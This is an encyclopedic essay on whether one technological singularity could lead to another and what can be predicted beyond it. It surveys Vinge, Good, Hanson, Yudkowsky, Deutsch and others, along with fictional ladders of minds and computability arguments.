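# Whether one technological singularity would lead to another, and what can be predicted beyond it

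## What a singularity is, and what a second one would mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition, usually the creation of minds far more capable than human ones, after which the models people use to predict events stop working. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A posthuman is a descendant or creation of humans with capacities far outside the human range. Most writing on the subject is about whether and when the transition will come. Less has been written about whether posthumans would face a singularity of their own, which would make the first one the start of a series, and about whether people living before the transition can know anything useful about the world after it.

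The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving well, as 1/x does at x = 0. Physicists apply it to the centre of a black hole, where their equations fail similarly. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell applied a related idea to human affairs. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts that he wrote of "singular points", such as a rock balanced on a mountainside or the spark that kindles a forest, where an imperceptible push decides the outcome and prediction becomes impossible. Such points are common and don't require a superior mind. Later writers on technology, by contrast, said prediction would fail because the beings who decide what happens next would think better than the people trying to forecast them.

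### From von Neumann to Vinge

The technological use of the word "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) sets this remark beside a 1965 passage by the statistician I. J. Good. The two are often paired, although von Neumann, as Ulam reports it, was talking about the pace of change, while Good was talking about minds.

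Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

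Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, linked the word "singularity" to the argument about greater-than-human intelligence. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA symposium, defines the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new ...". It lists four ways of reaching it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He still thought that range reasonable in a 2003 note, which is included in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013).

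Vinge differed from both predecessors. Von Neumann seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary progress, which without superhuman minds would produce only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. In Vinge's view, Good was right about the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humankind's tool. Vinge also added the claim about foresight, reporting that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the near future.

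Vinge wrote in 1993 that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, there seems no reason why that progress should not include the creation of still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale. But he treated this whole series as one event. If each generation of machines designs a better one, an observer may count the whole runaway process as a single singularity or each step as a new one, and neither Good's argument nor Vinge's essay settles which. To count as a second singularity, a step would have to stand in the same relation to the improved minds as the first did to people, which requires more than further improvement.

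By 2026 the heads of AI companies were using "singularity" for something already under way. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July of that year that "we are now, like, in the singularity", Elon Musk wrote much the same, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of standing in its "foothills", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). In this sense, the singularity means that machines have begun to speed up their own development, although Axios noted that people still chose the research goals and checked the results. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts this gradual picture with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view of the singularity as an unmistakable break that makes technological progress impossible to predict. Altman also said that he had begun, for the first time in more than a decade, to think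 about "the next thing" after superintelligence. But a singularity in his gradual sense could pass without anyone's forecasts failing, and asking whether a second would follow would mean little more than asking whether progress continues.

### The discussion of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson made the most useful early attempt to distinguish these meanings. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* explains that the singularity had been the topic of thousands of conversations, but that they ranged so widely that people rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen people, including Hanson, wrote comments, but Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson were invited and wrote nothing. Vinge then replied to the comments, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join an open debate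 on the email list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for using technology to transform the human condition.

Two sets of distinctions from the commentaries have lasted. The writer Damien Broderick passed on a division that Sandberg had made, in a piece that a 2013 anthology reprints next to Sandberg's *Models of Technological Singularity*. Sandberg had found three versions of the singularity in circulation:

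- *Transcension*: people turn, by augmentation or by copying their minds into computers, into something completely different and unknowable.
- *Inflection point*: progress follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the place where it stops speeding up and begins to slow.
- *Prediction horizon*: a date after which people today cannot predict or understand much of what is going on.

Sandberg considered transcension the most dangerous of these because it is so overwhelming that discussion tends to end with the claim that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards. Broderick added that a prediction horizon resembles transcension only because of human ignorance. A future can be too strange to forecast even if nobody in it rewrites the laws of physics.

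The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three claims about the singularity. *Verticality* is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast, *superintelligence* that minds far beyond the human will come into existence, and *unpredictability* that we cannot know the future past a certain point. Vinge seemed to Bostrom to believe all three, but it was unclear which of them belonged to the definition. If development became extremely fast and superintelligence arrived, but people had foreseen a good deal of what followed, it would be unclear whether a singularity had occurred or Vinge had been wrong to predict one. Bostrom granted that this is a purely verbal question, but thought it worth settling before anyone argued about the substance. By 2009 Sandberg could list nine meanings of the word, including self-improving technology, a crisis brought on by growing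 complexity, and progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which few if any people found plausible. He credited Bostrom with having seen that most of them fall into three groups: accelerating change, prediction horizons, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence.

Vinge softened his claim in his replies. He wrote that critics used to object mainly that nobody could build a machine equal to a human, but now most often criticized his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He restated his position to say that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continued for some years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of the claim and still found it very credible. He also denied that anything had to become infinite. He had liked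 the mathematical metaphor because it suggested a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary, which implies that some description is still possible.

Vinge's intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's objection. Hanson had rejected Vinge's comparison of humans with goldfish and argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if perhaps slowly. Over the previous five or ten years, Vinge had also come to find a calmer view more and more plausible. On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one. It would rely on an enormous amount of processing outside its awareness, much as people rely on mental work they never notice. The result would be a creature rather like a person with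 extraordinarily good intuition, which people can imagine fairly well.

Vinge told Bostrom that he saw verticality as just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence, a view he based mostly on analogy with past progress. In an aside that bears directly on a second singularity, he added that he imagined "one or two phases beyond this". He called this a frail and indefensible conjecture, so it would be unfair to treat it as a theory.

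### What a second singularity would repeat

Whether a singularity could happen twice depends on what the word means. If it means the inflection point of an S-shaped growth curve, a civilisation could reach a second only by starting a new curve, because each curve has one such point and growth slows after it. A burst of very rapid growth could recur more easily. Sandberg observes that Hanson's growth model is unique in containing several past singularities, meaning radical changes of phase between the eras of hunting, farming and industry. If such changes are enough for a singularity, people have already lived through more than one. But posthumans might go through a further burst of growth and foresee every stage of it, and it is hard to see why that should count as a singularity for them.

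Faster thinking alone is not enough for a second singularity either, because a posthuman whose successor is only a faster copy of itself knows quite well what sort of mind to expect. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs very fast "weakly" superhuman, and kept the term "strong superhumanity" for minds that differ from ours in more than speed.

That leaves superintelligence and unpredictability. The first creation of a greater-than-human mind can happen only once, but superhuman minds could go on to create others that exceed them as far as they exceed us. Unpredictability is also relative, because how far ahead anyone can predict depends on who is predicting. A second singularity would therefore have to repeat both, with posthumans in the place that humans occupy in the first. Transcension would also recur, at least if posthumans became the new kind of mind instead of building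 it.

Max More, a philosopher and another of the 1998 commentators, later complicated this by distinguishing two kinds of prediction horizon in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002). Some people fix the horizon at a particular date, often around 2035, when they expect a sudden break. More pointed out that the horizon can also move. As progress accelerates, people see fewer years ahead, but the horizon still shifts outward as they advance. Nobody can cross a moving horizon, so nobody can cross a second one. Kurzweil went further and argued that someone will always be able to understand the changes under way, though it may be a superintelligence at the leading edge. If so, only minds that stay behind will meet changes they cannot understand. But his argument is about understanding changes as they occur. A mind might understand each change when it arrives without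 having predicted it, and a second singularity requires only that failure of prediction.

A natural name for a singularity beyond the singularity is "supersingularity", though the word is rare in this sense and mathematicians already use it for an unrelated property of certain elliptic curves. Here it could mean two things. On the *repeated reading*, each new class of minds meets a transition it cannot see beyond. On the *cumulative reading*, a series of transitions adds up to a break different in kind from each of them. Neither implies the other. Transitions might follow one another without end and never add up to a different kind of break. Or each class of minds might foresee what comes next fairly well, while none could foresee the end of the whole series. The cumulative reading also needs an explanation of how a series can have an end. For instance, if each step takes half as long as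 the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite time.

The idea of a second singularity mostly goes by other names, and its fullest version is fiction. Orion's Arm's *Singularities, Toposophy, and Singularity Levels* describes a shared science-fiction setting with six "singularity levels". The second level is to the first as the first is to ordinary human thought, and what happens at each level is unpredictable, even inconceivable, to minds below it. The study of these ascents is called "toposophy", a term borrowed from the novelist Stanisław Lem. This scale matches the repeated reading almost exactly. The fifth level also partly fits the cumulative reading, since some in the setting regard it as the last at which individuality, as humans know it, survives. A fictional scale is not evidence that real minds come in levels, and the setting also allows fractional levels (1.1, 1.2 and so on),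 which make the divisions look less sharp.

### Two strengths of unpredictability

Both readings depend on how strictly "cannot foresee" is meant. *Strong unpredictability* is the claim that people can now know nothing useful about the world after a singularity. *Weak unpredictability* is the claim that people can know some things about that world, though it is harder to foresee than past futures were. Vinge's mild form is a version of the weak claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), found the same gap within what he called the Event Horizon school, which he took Vinge to advocate. Its core claim is that smarter-than-human minds will make a future different in kind from those in most science fiction. Its strong claim is that only a mind at least as smart could know what such a mind would do, so the future after its arrival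 is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky also noted that the strong claim conflicts with another popular one, that the growth curve of computing power can be extended past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099.

Bostrom's objection to the strong claim was practical. If nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect the world after a singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make the singularity go well. This is an undesirable consequence of believing the claim, but it does not show that the claim is false. Still, Vinge himself did not act as if the claim were true. He hoped for a "soft takeoff", a transition lasting decades or more than a century, and in the later version of his essay he judged it much easier to plan for than a "hard takeoff" of a few hundred hours. In his answer to Hanson, he said that if the takeoff is soft, speculating about what superhumans might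 be like is a matter of life and death.

Strong unpredictability is also hard to reconcile logically with the repeated reading. To say that posthumans will meet a transition they cannot see past is to make an informative claim about the world after the first singularity. If people can know nothing useful about that world, they cannot know whether anyone in it will face a second singularity. Someone who argues for a series of singularities is therefore relying on the weak claim, at least as far as humans are concerned.

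## The argument from analogy: animals, humans, posthumans and what comes after them

The usual case for a series of singularities is an analogy. Vinge supplied the first half of it in 1993, when he wrote that machines able to run thought experiments far faster than people would make the world as different from the human past as humans are from "the lower animals". He also likened people faced with posthumans to goldfish faced with people. Carrying the comparison one step further gives an argument for the repeated reading:

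1. Animals cannot foresee human affairs.
2. Posthumans will exceed humans by as much as humans exceed animals, so humans cannot foresee posthuman affairs.
3. Posthumans will build minds that exceed them by as much again.
4. Therefore posthumans, too, will face a future that they cannot foresee.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that a mind fails to foresee what a greater mind will do because of the size of the gap between them. If animals fail for some other reason, we can infer nothing from their failure about humans, let alone posthumans. The argument also supports only one more singularity. For the series to continue without end, each new class of minds would have to build another equally far above itself.

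"As much again" is also vague. A child who has grown from 60 to 120 centimetres has gained 60 centimetres and doubled in height, so growing "as much again" could mean reaching 180 centimetres or 240. The problem is worse for intelligence, because there is no agreed scale on which to place a goldfish, a person and a posthuman. People who find the argument persuasive tend to picture such a scale anyway. On the Extropians list, Eugene Leitl asked whether it wasn't presumptuous to think that similar increases could not top the "bipedal ape". Damien Sullivan (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, replied that it was no more presumptuous than assuming that no future programming language will be able to compute more than today's can.

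### What goldfish and insects can predict

A goldfish cannot foresee what its owner, or even another goldfish, will do next year. If animals have no long-range foresight even about their equals, then the gap between them and us is not what stops them from predicting us, and the comparison gives the gap principle very little support. Hanson made a similar reply to Vinge, saying that goldfish seem incapable of any abstract thought, while people are capable of it. Whether human understanding is general enough to make the analogy fail altogether is a separate question.

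The programmer Hal Finney (1998) questioned whether animals understand humans as poorly as the argument assumes. He began from the claim that posthumans will be as far above people as people are above insects, and that people therefore have no more hope of understanding posthumans than insects have of understanding human society. He observed that insects probably understand nothing in our sense of the word, so the comparison needs a version of "understanding" that an insect is capable of, and he chose prediction. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and responds to its own hunger, so its instincts amount to a model of the world, even if the butterfly is no more conscious than an industrial robot. One can then ask whether that model predicts humans as well as it predicts everything else, at its own level of detail.

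Finney thought butterflies predict human behaviour reasonably well. They avoid large animals, including people, and because some people try to catch them, he counted this as a successful prediction. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived off humans for a very long time without any model of human society. By the same reasoning, people might predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour even if they could not come close to thinking as posthumans do. Finney suggested that Hanson's arguments from selection and evolution might be predictions of this sort.

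Finney's argument is a good reply to the claim that animals can foresee nothing about us, but it has two weaknesses as a guide to a singularity. First, it uses only insects that did well, and a fair count would include those that did badly because their instincts suited a world without ploughs or insecticide. Second, and more seriously, lice have had many generations to adapt to human hosts through natural selection, whereas people before a singularity have never met a posthuman. Finney's insects are therefore better evidence that humans could learn to live around posthumans than that humans could foresee them. However, people, unlike lice, can reason about things they have never met.

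In 1998, Bostrom granted that posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, in the sense that we might be unable to imagine what their experiences feel like. But he denied that this would prevent us from making useful predictions about how they behave. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out the same year that a prediction need not be certain. Anyone with grounds for thinking some futures more probable than others can predict to some extent. By that standard, the inability to foresee one's successors is a matter of degree, for posthumans as well as for animals and humans.

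### The perceptual transcend

The analogy does not explain what would separate a posthuman mind from a human one, but Yudkowsky (1996) tried to in *Re: Singularity-worship*, a message to an email list. He described a mind as working with "semantic primitives", the elements it takes in as simple, and with the larger structures it builds from them. In his account, how smart a mind is depends on what it finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. He compared the difference between inventing and comprehending to the distinction in computer science between P and NP, which is roughly the difference between quickly finding the answer to a problem and quickly checking that a given answer is right.

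A "perceptual transcend" occurs when the structures of one generation become the primitives of the next. Things the earlier minds could invent are immediately obvious to the later minds, and things the earlier minds could comprehend with effort are obvious once the later minds see them. Yudkowsky wrote that one such step from now, a mind could perceive the whole of human knowledge in "a single flash of experience", much as people take in a picture.

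In a message he sent the next day, Yudkowsky listed causal links, visual images and motor skills among the primitives of human thought. Suppose that a person takes in one causal link at a time and can hold five together as a single explanation: drought shrinks the harvest, the small harvest raises the price of bread, the high price brings crowds into the streets, soldiers fire on the crowds, and the shooting brings down the government. A mind one transcend further on sees that whole explanation as one element, as simple as "drought shrinks the harvest" is to us. If it can also hold five elements together, its explanations contain 25 of the original links. It might take in at once how five such crises in neighbouring countries set one another off. After a second transcend, the number is 125. In general, a mind that can combine *k* elements builds structures of *k*ⁿ⁺¹ original links after *n*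 transcends.

The figure of five is only illustrative. The gap is that a person can follow 25 links on paper, one after another, without ever seeing them as a whole. Yudkowsky thought this ability made no practical difference, because human brains would need billions of years of labour to simulate such a mind. Sullivan (1996), then posting as "Twirlip of Greymist", replied that the ability was decisive in principle. He argued that a dog would never arrive at human thought, even in a billion years, so if a human could simulate a superior mind at all, however slowly, the gap between humans and posthumans is not like the gap between dogs and humans.

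Yudkowsky considered a perceptual transcend fairly easy to engineer, given enormous computing power. He left open whether new kinds of structure would appear on top of the new primitives. If they did not, one could still build a superior mind by arranging the new primitives in the old patterns, which is all that happens in the example above. He also described a worst case, in which the machinery automates all progress and conscious creativity plays no part.

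He thought that one perceptual transcend would be a singularity "for all intents and purposes", but he doubted that another would follow, because there were "probably better ways of doing things". He had invented the idea in perhaps thirty seconds, and he had what he called an unjustified but probable faith that superior minds could improve on it. He was doubting a second perceptual transcend, not a second singularity, because superior minds that found a better way to improve themselves might go through a greater change than the one he had described. But his doubt leaves him without a mechanism for a second singularity, since the perceptual transcend was the only one he had offered.

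Repetition gives another reason to doubt that a series of perceptual transcends would be a series of singularities, because it makes each transcend easier to foresee. The formula above lets a human state the size of the second transcend before anyone has gone through the first. Minds that had gone through one would have detailed records of it, whereas no ape left an account of becoming human. If every transition worked the same way, each class of minds would have better evidence about its next transition than the previous class had about its own. The second transition would have to be of a new kind to surprise posthumans as much as the first would surprise humans.

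### Minds that build better minds

Max More's 1998 commentary supports the claim that posthumans will build minds far above their own, although most of it attacks the idea of a sudden singularity. More expected a "surge" instead, and thought that enormous improvements in intelligence might take decades or even centuries. But he accepted that once superintelligence existed, it should be easier to develop "super-superintelligence", just as it is easier for people to develop superintelligence than it would be for any animal to develop a human mind.

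Natural selection produced the human mind without any animal intending it. More's comparison makes it plausible that cleverer creatures are better at designing minds, but it doesn't show how far each new mind would surpass its designers. It may even count against a second singularity. If superintelligent designers find their task easier than we find ours, it is probably because they understand minds better, and people who understand what they are building are usually less surprised by it.

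Better hardware alone would not sustain a series of singularities for long. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator of 1998, imagined that people could already model the intelligence of a small insect and that forty years later they had a million times the memory and processing speed. He wrote that they would get only "a lot of very fast insects". Anything better would require better design methods, which either slow humans or automated evolution would have to find. Similarly, posthumans with vast computing power but no new ideas about design would get only very fast posthumans.

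Vinge imagined a law that would have this effect, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If hardware improved a thousandfold at each stage, going from a thousand units to a million would double what the software could do. The next improvement, to a billion, would increase that by only half, and the one after by only a third. Each class of minds would still exceed its predecessor, but by a smaller proportion each time, and eventually the word "singularity" would no longer fit.

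Vinge imagined analysts giving this explanation in 2050 if no singularity had come; he did not present it as a true principle. But in a message to the Extropians list that September, he ranked the failure to get beyond software engineering as the second most likely outcome, after a very hard takeoff. He was thinking of a limit that would prevent the first singularity, but such a limit could just as well take hold afterward and prevent the second.

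Vinge's own conjecture about "one or two phases beyond" the singularity belongs to a list of phases, and the list suggests what he thought drives the series. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, quotes it as far as the present:

- Before humans, life adapted by natural selection, which Vinge regarded as a kind of simulation that runs at the speed of the real world because it is the real world.
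- Humans can run simulations in their heads, and so adapt several orders of magnitude faster.
- Humans are now developing devices that run simulations faster than brains can.

The quotation leaves out the later phases, and the steps between the phases it includes differ in kind. From the first phase to the second, simulation moved from the world into a mind, so a creature could try out an action without risking its life. From the second to the third, simulation mainly becomes faster. Finney added that machine simulations can also be larger and more accurate than mental ones, citing the chess computer Deep Blue, which could examine billions of positions without a mistake. A further phase that brought only more speed and size would still be hard to present as a second break in understanding.

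Hanson read Vinge as claiming that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved, and he doubted that speed drives progress at all. He argued that progress had accelerated greatly over the previous hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed. Computers had also become vastly faster over the twentieth century, but by 1998 this had had little effect on the growth of the world economy. His second point now looks weaker than his first, since by 2026 leading figures in AI were describing machines that had begun to speed up their own development. The first is still a reason not to treat Vinge's phases as a law, because something other than processor speed must have caused most of the acceleration in human history.

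Yudkowsky's 1998 commentary gives a different reason to doubt that there would be a series of singularities. He defined the singularity as runaway positive feedback, in which smarter minds build superintelligences that then rebuild themselves. He wrote that once this cycle takes off in software, it does not stop, and that the whole process could take a fraction of a second. More's super-superintelligence would then arise during the first singularity. No class of minds along the way would last long enough to look ahead and find that it could not predict what came next, except perhaps the final one, which by hypothesis has no successor. In this account, minds do go on building better minds, but that does not imply a second singularity.

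### Extending a series from one or two cases

Even if each step of the argument is plausible on its own, the evidence for the series as a whole is thin. Only the step from animals to humans is complete, and in that step no mind built another. The step from humans to posthumans is at best under way, and nobody has observed the step from posthumans to their successors, which is the one the argument is about. The first two steps would be consistent with a series that continues, but also with one that levels off immediately afterwards.

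Sullivan made this objection to Yudkowsky at the start of their exchange in 1996. He wrote that one cannot extrapolate up "a damage gradient" (apparently the range from damaged minds to healthy ones) and assume that the curve will keep going, because "it could plateau at some universal point". Yudkowsky answered that he at least had a model of how minds could rise further, while Sullivan had no model to support his denial. That was a fair reply about the first step, but Yudkowsky's model covered only that step, so he was no better placed than Sullivan to say what would happen beyond it.

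The series has more cases if it includes things other than individual minds. Sullivan argued in 1998 that companies and markets are already superintelligences of a kind. He noted that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them, under chief executives who base their decisions on a superhuman amount of earlier work by other people. Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference suggesting that this version of the singularity happened centuries ago. If companies count, they add a case that doesn't support the analogy, because people who live among large companies can predict much of what they do, for instance that they will try to make money. A superhuman ability to get things done would then have arrived without any general failure of prediction.

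The number of steps also depends on how we divide the scale. Lizards, monkeys and chimpanzees fall between a goldfish and a person, and nothing in the analogy explains why the whole distance should count as one step rather than twenty. Vinge mentioned in passing that there might be "second and third rate superhumans" alongside the best ones, which would mean there were intermediate levels between humans and the best superhumans too.

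### Ladders in fiction

The fullest accounts of a ladder of minds are in fiction, where an author can invent the missing steps. Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* consists of lectures by a supercomputer called Golem XIV. Golem uses graphs to show that its intellect is already beyond the human range, including Einstein's and Newton's, then explains that an earlier military supercomputer, Honest Annie, far surpasses it. A fictional afterword, dated 2047 and attributed to Richard Popp, reports that a colleague wanted to include Golem's answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, but the machine abruptly stopped communicating and nobody knows why. The *Golem XIV* page on Lem's official website, Lem.pl, describes the book as a vision of artificial intelligence developing beyond our cosmos and beyond the cognition available within it.

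The book thus has at least three ranks of mind, and Golem, in the middle, knows that Annie stands above it. Golem can say roughly how much greater Annie is without being able to do what Annie does. In the Polish scholarly article *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej*, Karolina Owczarek reads the book as an example of a technological singularity. Golem's lectures are not a reliable guide to Lem's own forecast. In Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon*, Lem endorses many of Golem's views about the accidental creation of humankind but rejects its opinion that human emotions are redundant.

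The shared science-fiction setting Orion's Arm is more systematic, with six numbered levels. According to its *Singularity Levels*, a mind at the first level thinks thousands of times faster than a human and solves problems that no human can, perhaps in a body of human size. A third-level mind generally needs a processor as big as a moon, or several the size of asteroids. A sixth-level mind occupies thousands of processors as big as Jupiter, and still larger structures. Moving from one level to the next means breaking through a limit of complexity, which is very hard and takes fundamentally new forms of thought as well as new hardware. A new form of thought at each level would explain why experience of one transition is no preparation for the next, an explanation that Yudkowsky's perceptual transcends lacked.

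But Orion's Arm only asserts this. It can describe the hardware of a sixth-level mind and the wormholes that mind builds, but it can only call the mind's thoughts incomprehensible. In the setting, a lower mind cannot measure the level of a higher one, so the characters have to take much of the scale on faith. Some believe in an indefinite number of singularities, others hold that further ascent is impossible or dangerous, and nobody can explain the apparent absence of minds above the sixth level. Neither Lem's book nor Orion's Arm is evidence that real minds form a ladder. At most, they show what someone who believed in such a ladder would also have to believe, including that there is a source of new forms of thought that never runs out.

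### A horizon that moves with the observer

Even if the ladder does exist, the minds climbing it might never meet a future they cannot foresee. Chislenko preferred the term "concept horizon" to "singularity", because a horizon implies an observer, has many possible points of entry and keeps an "ever-elusive position". He no longer expected a single moment at which development would break off unpredictably. He thought that for most people the singularity had in effect already arrived, since they had never had a working model of where civilisation was going and the future would look to them about as confusing as the present. Research groups, however, might build better and better models of the same events. The SF Encyclopedia records a similar view, that earlier versions of our own culture could not have predicted present-day life with its phones and networks. If that is right, humanity has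 already crossed a horizon that earlier people could not see past, and no generation noticed a sudden break.

A short post, *The event horizon is near*, makes the point with black holes. A distant observer can never know anything beyond the event horizon, but to someone falling in, the horizon always appears to be further down. In general relativity the falling traveller does cross it, and if the black hole is large enough, notices nothing special when that happens. People could likewise pass a point that others had thought impenetrable and still see some way ahead.

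This can happen because one mind may be able to foresee what a second will do, and the second what a third will do, even though the first cannot foresee the third. Imagine a long series of improvements in which every mind can foresee what minds up to ten steps above it will do, but no further. A mind that stays at the bottom cannot foresee events once others have passed the tenth step, so it experiences a singularity. A mind that takes each step as it comes lives through the same history, but it can always foresee the next ten steps. Any fixed class of minds therefore has a future it cannot foresee, as the repeated reading requires, but minds that keep improving never experience a singularity.

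*Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, a 1999 message, predicts that among posthumans the gap between those who keep up and those who do not will persist after the transition and grow steeper, until people three years old who refuse to keep up are complaining about the younger generation. In *peri singular*, Mark Pesce (2026) similarly describes the approach to the first singularity as a gradient. He calls the present "peri-singular", a period of indefinite length inside the transition. Vinge once called him a "gradualist", and he still accepts the label, although he now thinks the rate of change is beginning to confound people's capacity to manage it.

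The moving horizon helps only minds that are themselves improved, and only in steps smaller than the distance they can see. In the example, nobody below a jump of twenty steps could see across it. People who build a superintelligence and remain as they are have the same view as the mind at the bottom of the series, however gradually the machine improves. Posthumans would face the same choice. If they raise their own abilities little by little, they may never meet a second singularity, but if they build separate successors and stay as they are, the successors may eventually advance further than they can see.

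## Whether there are levels of understanding above the human

One class of minds is a level above another only if it can understand something that the lower class never could, however long it tried. Being faster or larger is not enough. Some writers deny that any mind could be above humans in this sense. They think general understanding is a threshold that people have passed and goldfish have not, and that minds past it differ only in speed and memory. If so, humans could learn to understand posthumans, posthumans could learn to understand their successors, and no later transition would bring a new kind of barrier. Others think human understanding has its own limits, which later minds could pass as we have passed those of the goldfish.

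### The ceiling on computation

Hanson's 1998 reply to Vinge was an early version of the threshold view. He denied that minds form a single ranking in which no creature can understand one much more intelligent than itself. He pointed out that theories of language, logic and computation sharply distinguish general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, from far more restricted ones. He concluded that a mind's ability to understand the general nature of another should depend mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all, as goldfish apparently cannot, and on how much it knows about minds. We might need new concepts to understand the most capable future minds, but Hanson saw little reason to think nobody could explain those concepts to us.

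In *PHIL*, a message to the Extropians list, Damien Sullivan (1996) had already based a similar argument on the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, by following a finite table of rules. The table determines what the machine does, such as adding or sorting. A *universal* Turing machine can read the table of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitate that machine step by step, so it can do anything that any Turing machine can do without new parts, given enough tape and time. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists widely accept, Turing machines can carry out any procedure that someone could spell out as definite steps.

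People with pencil and paper can follow such a table, so they can act as universal Turing machines as long as they have enough paper and time. Sullivan inferred that the universe could hardly contain a problem that people were unable to comprehend, except perhaps why anything exists. A greater mind might think faster, or hold ideas too big for a human memory, but he compared this to the difference between a Pentium processor and the older 8086. He had seen no evidence of a mind above ours that differed in kind, as any computer differs from a wristwatch. Even a mind that found all human knowledge obvious from birth would only reach further truths sooner, and a broad-minded person with enough time might still reach them too. His thesis was that every sentient being, including every undamaged human, can comprehend the same things. He called it "very vague" and said he might never know if he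 was wrong.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, had trouble with only one part of the singularity idea, the claim that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He argued that past a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, though some are faster. No computer is therefore as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata, which have a fixed amount of memory, even though the intuition behind the dog comparison would suggest one. A finite automaton cannot check whether every opening bracket in a text has a matching closing bracket if the brackets can nest to any depth, because at some depth it runs out of memory to keep count. A Turing machine can check any such text.

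Aaronson concluded that a much faster mind would not put history beyond our understanding, because we could play events back "in extreme slow motion". His example was a human who thinks ten thousand times faster than we do. An ordinary person would need ten thousand days, or about 27 years, to retrace one day of that human's thinking. This seriously weakens the ceiling as an argument against a singularity. A singularity is a failure of foresight, and someone who needs 27 years to work out what a faster mind will decide tomorrow can only understand the decision long after it is made.

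Speed alone could therefore produce a second and a third failure of this sort. If posthumans built minds ten thousand times faster than themselves, they would be as far behind those minds as we had been behind posthumans, and the same could happen again if those minds built faster ones. But each class would face a familiar sort of mind, so only the details would be unpredictable to it. A later version of Sullivan's message allows for something like this happening once, in a "practical singularity" where beings who think a thousand times faster than people overwhelm everyone else.

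Mathematicians can also describe machines above the ceiling. Turing imagined one that could consult an "oracle", a device that answers some question no Turing machine can settle, such as whether a given program will ever stop. For any machine of this kind, there are further questions that only a stronger oracle could answer, so the hierarchy of possible machines has no top. An imaginary machine could reach the first level above Turing machines by performing each step in half the time of the step before. It would complete infinitely many steps in a finite time, so it could run any program and report whether it ever stopped. No known physical process can do this, but it is the clearest example of the cumulative reading in the theory of computation, because only the whole infinite series of speed-ups gets past the ceiling.

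### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes the strongest claim for a threshold. His book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) argues that people can explain anything that has an explanation. A LessWrong post, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes his answer to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means that we lack something no machine could supply, he is in effect claiming that the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

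In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch treats hardware and software separately. On hardware, he considers the idea that another species might have a special part of the brain, for love or mathematical insight, that gives it thoughts we cannot have. He argues that such a part would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job, so a person born without the part could have it added. On software, he regards general explanation as an ability that a mind either has or lacks. He expects AI with this ability to arrive in a "jump to universality" from something much less powerful, and to have the same range of thought as people. He grants that other levels of universality are conceivable, but knows of no plausible argument for them.

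If Deutsch is right, the last jump in level of understanding happened when humans became able to explain things. Posthumans and their successors would then be at the same level as us, however much faster they thought.

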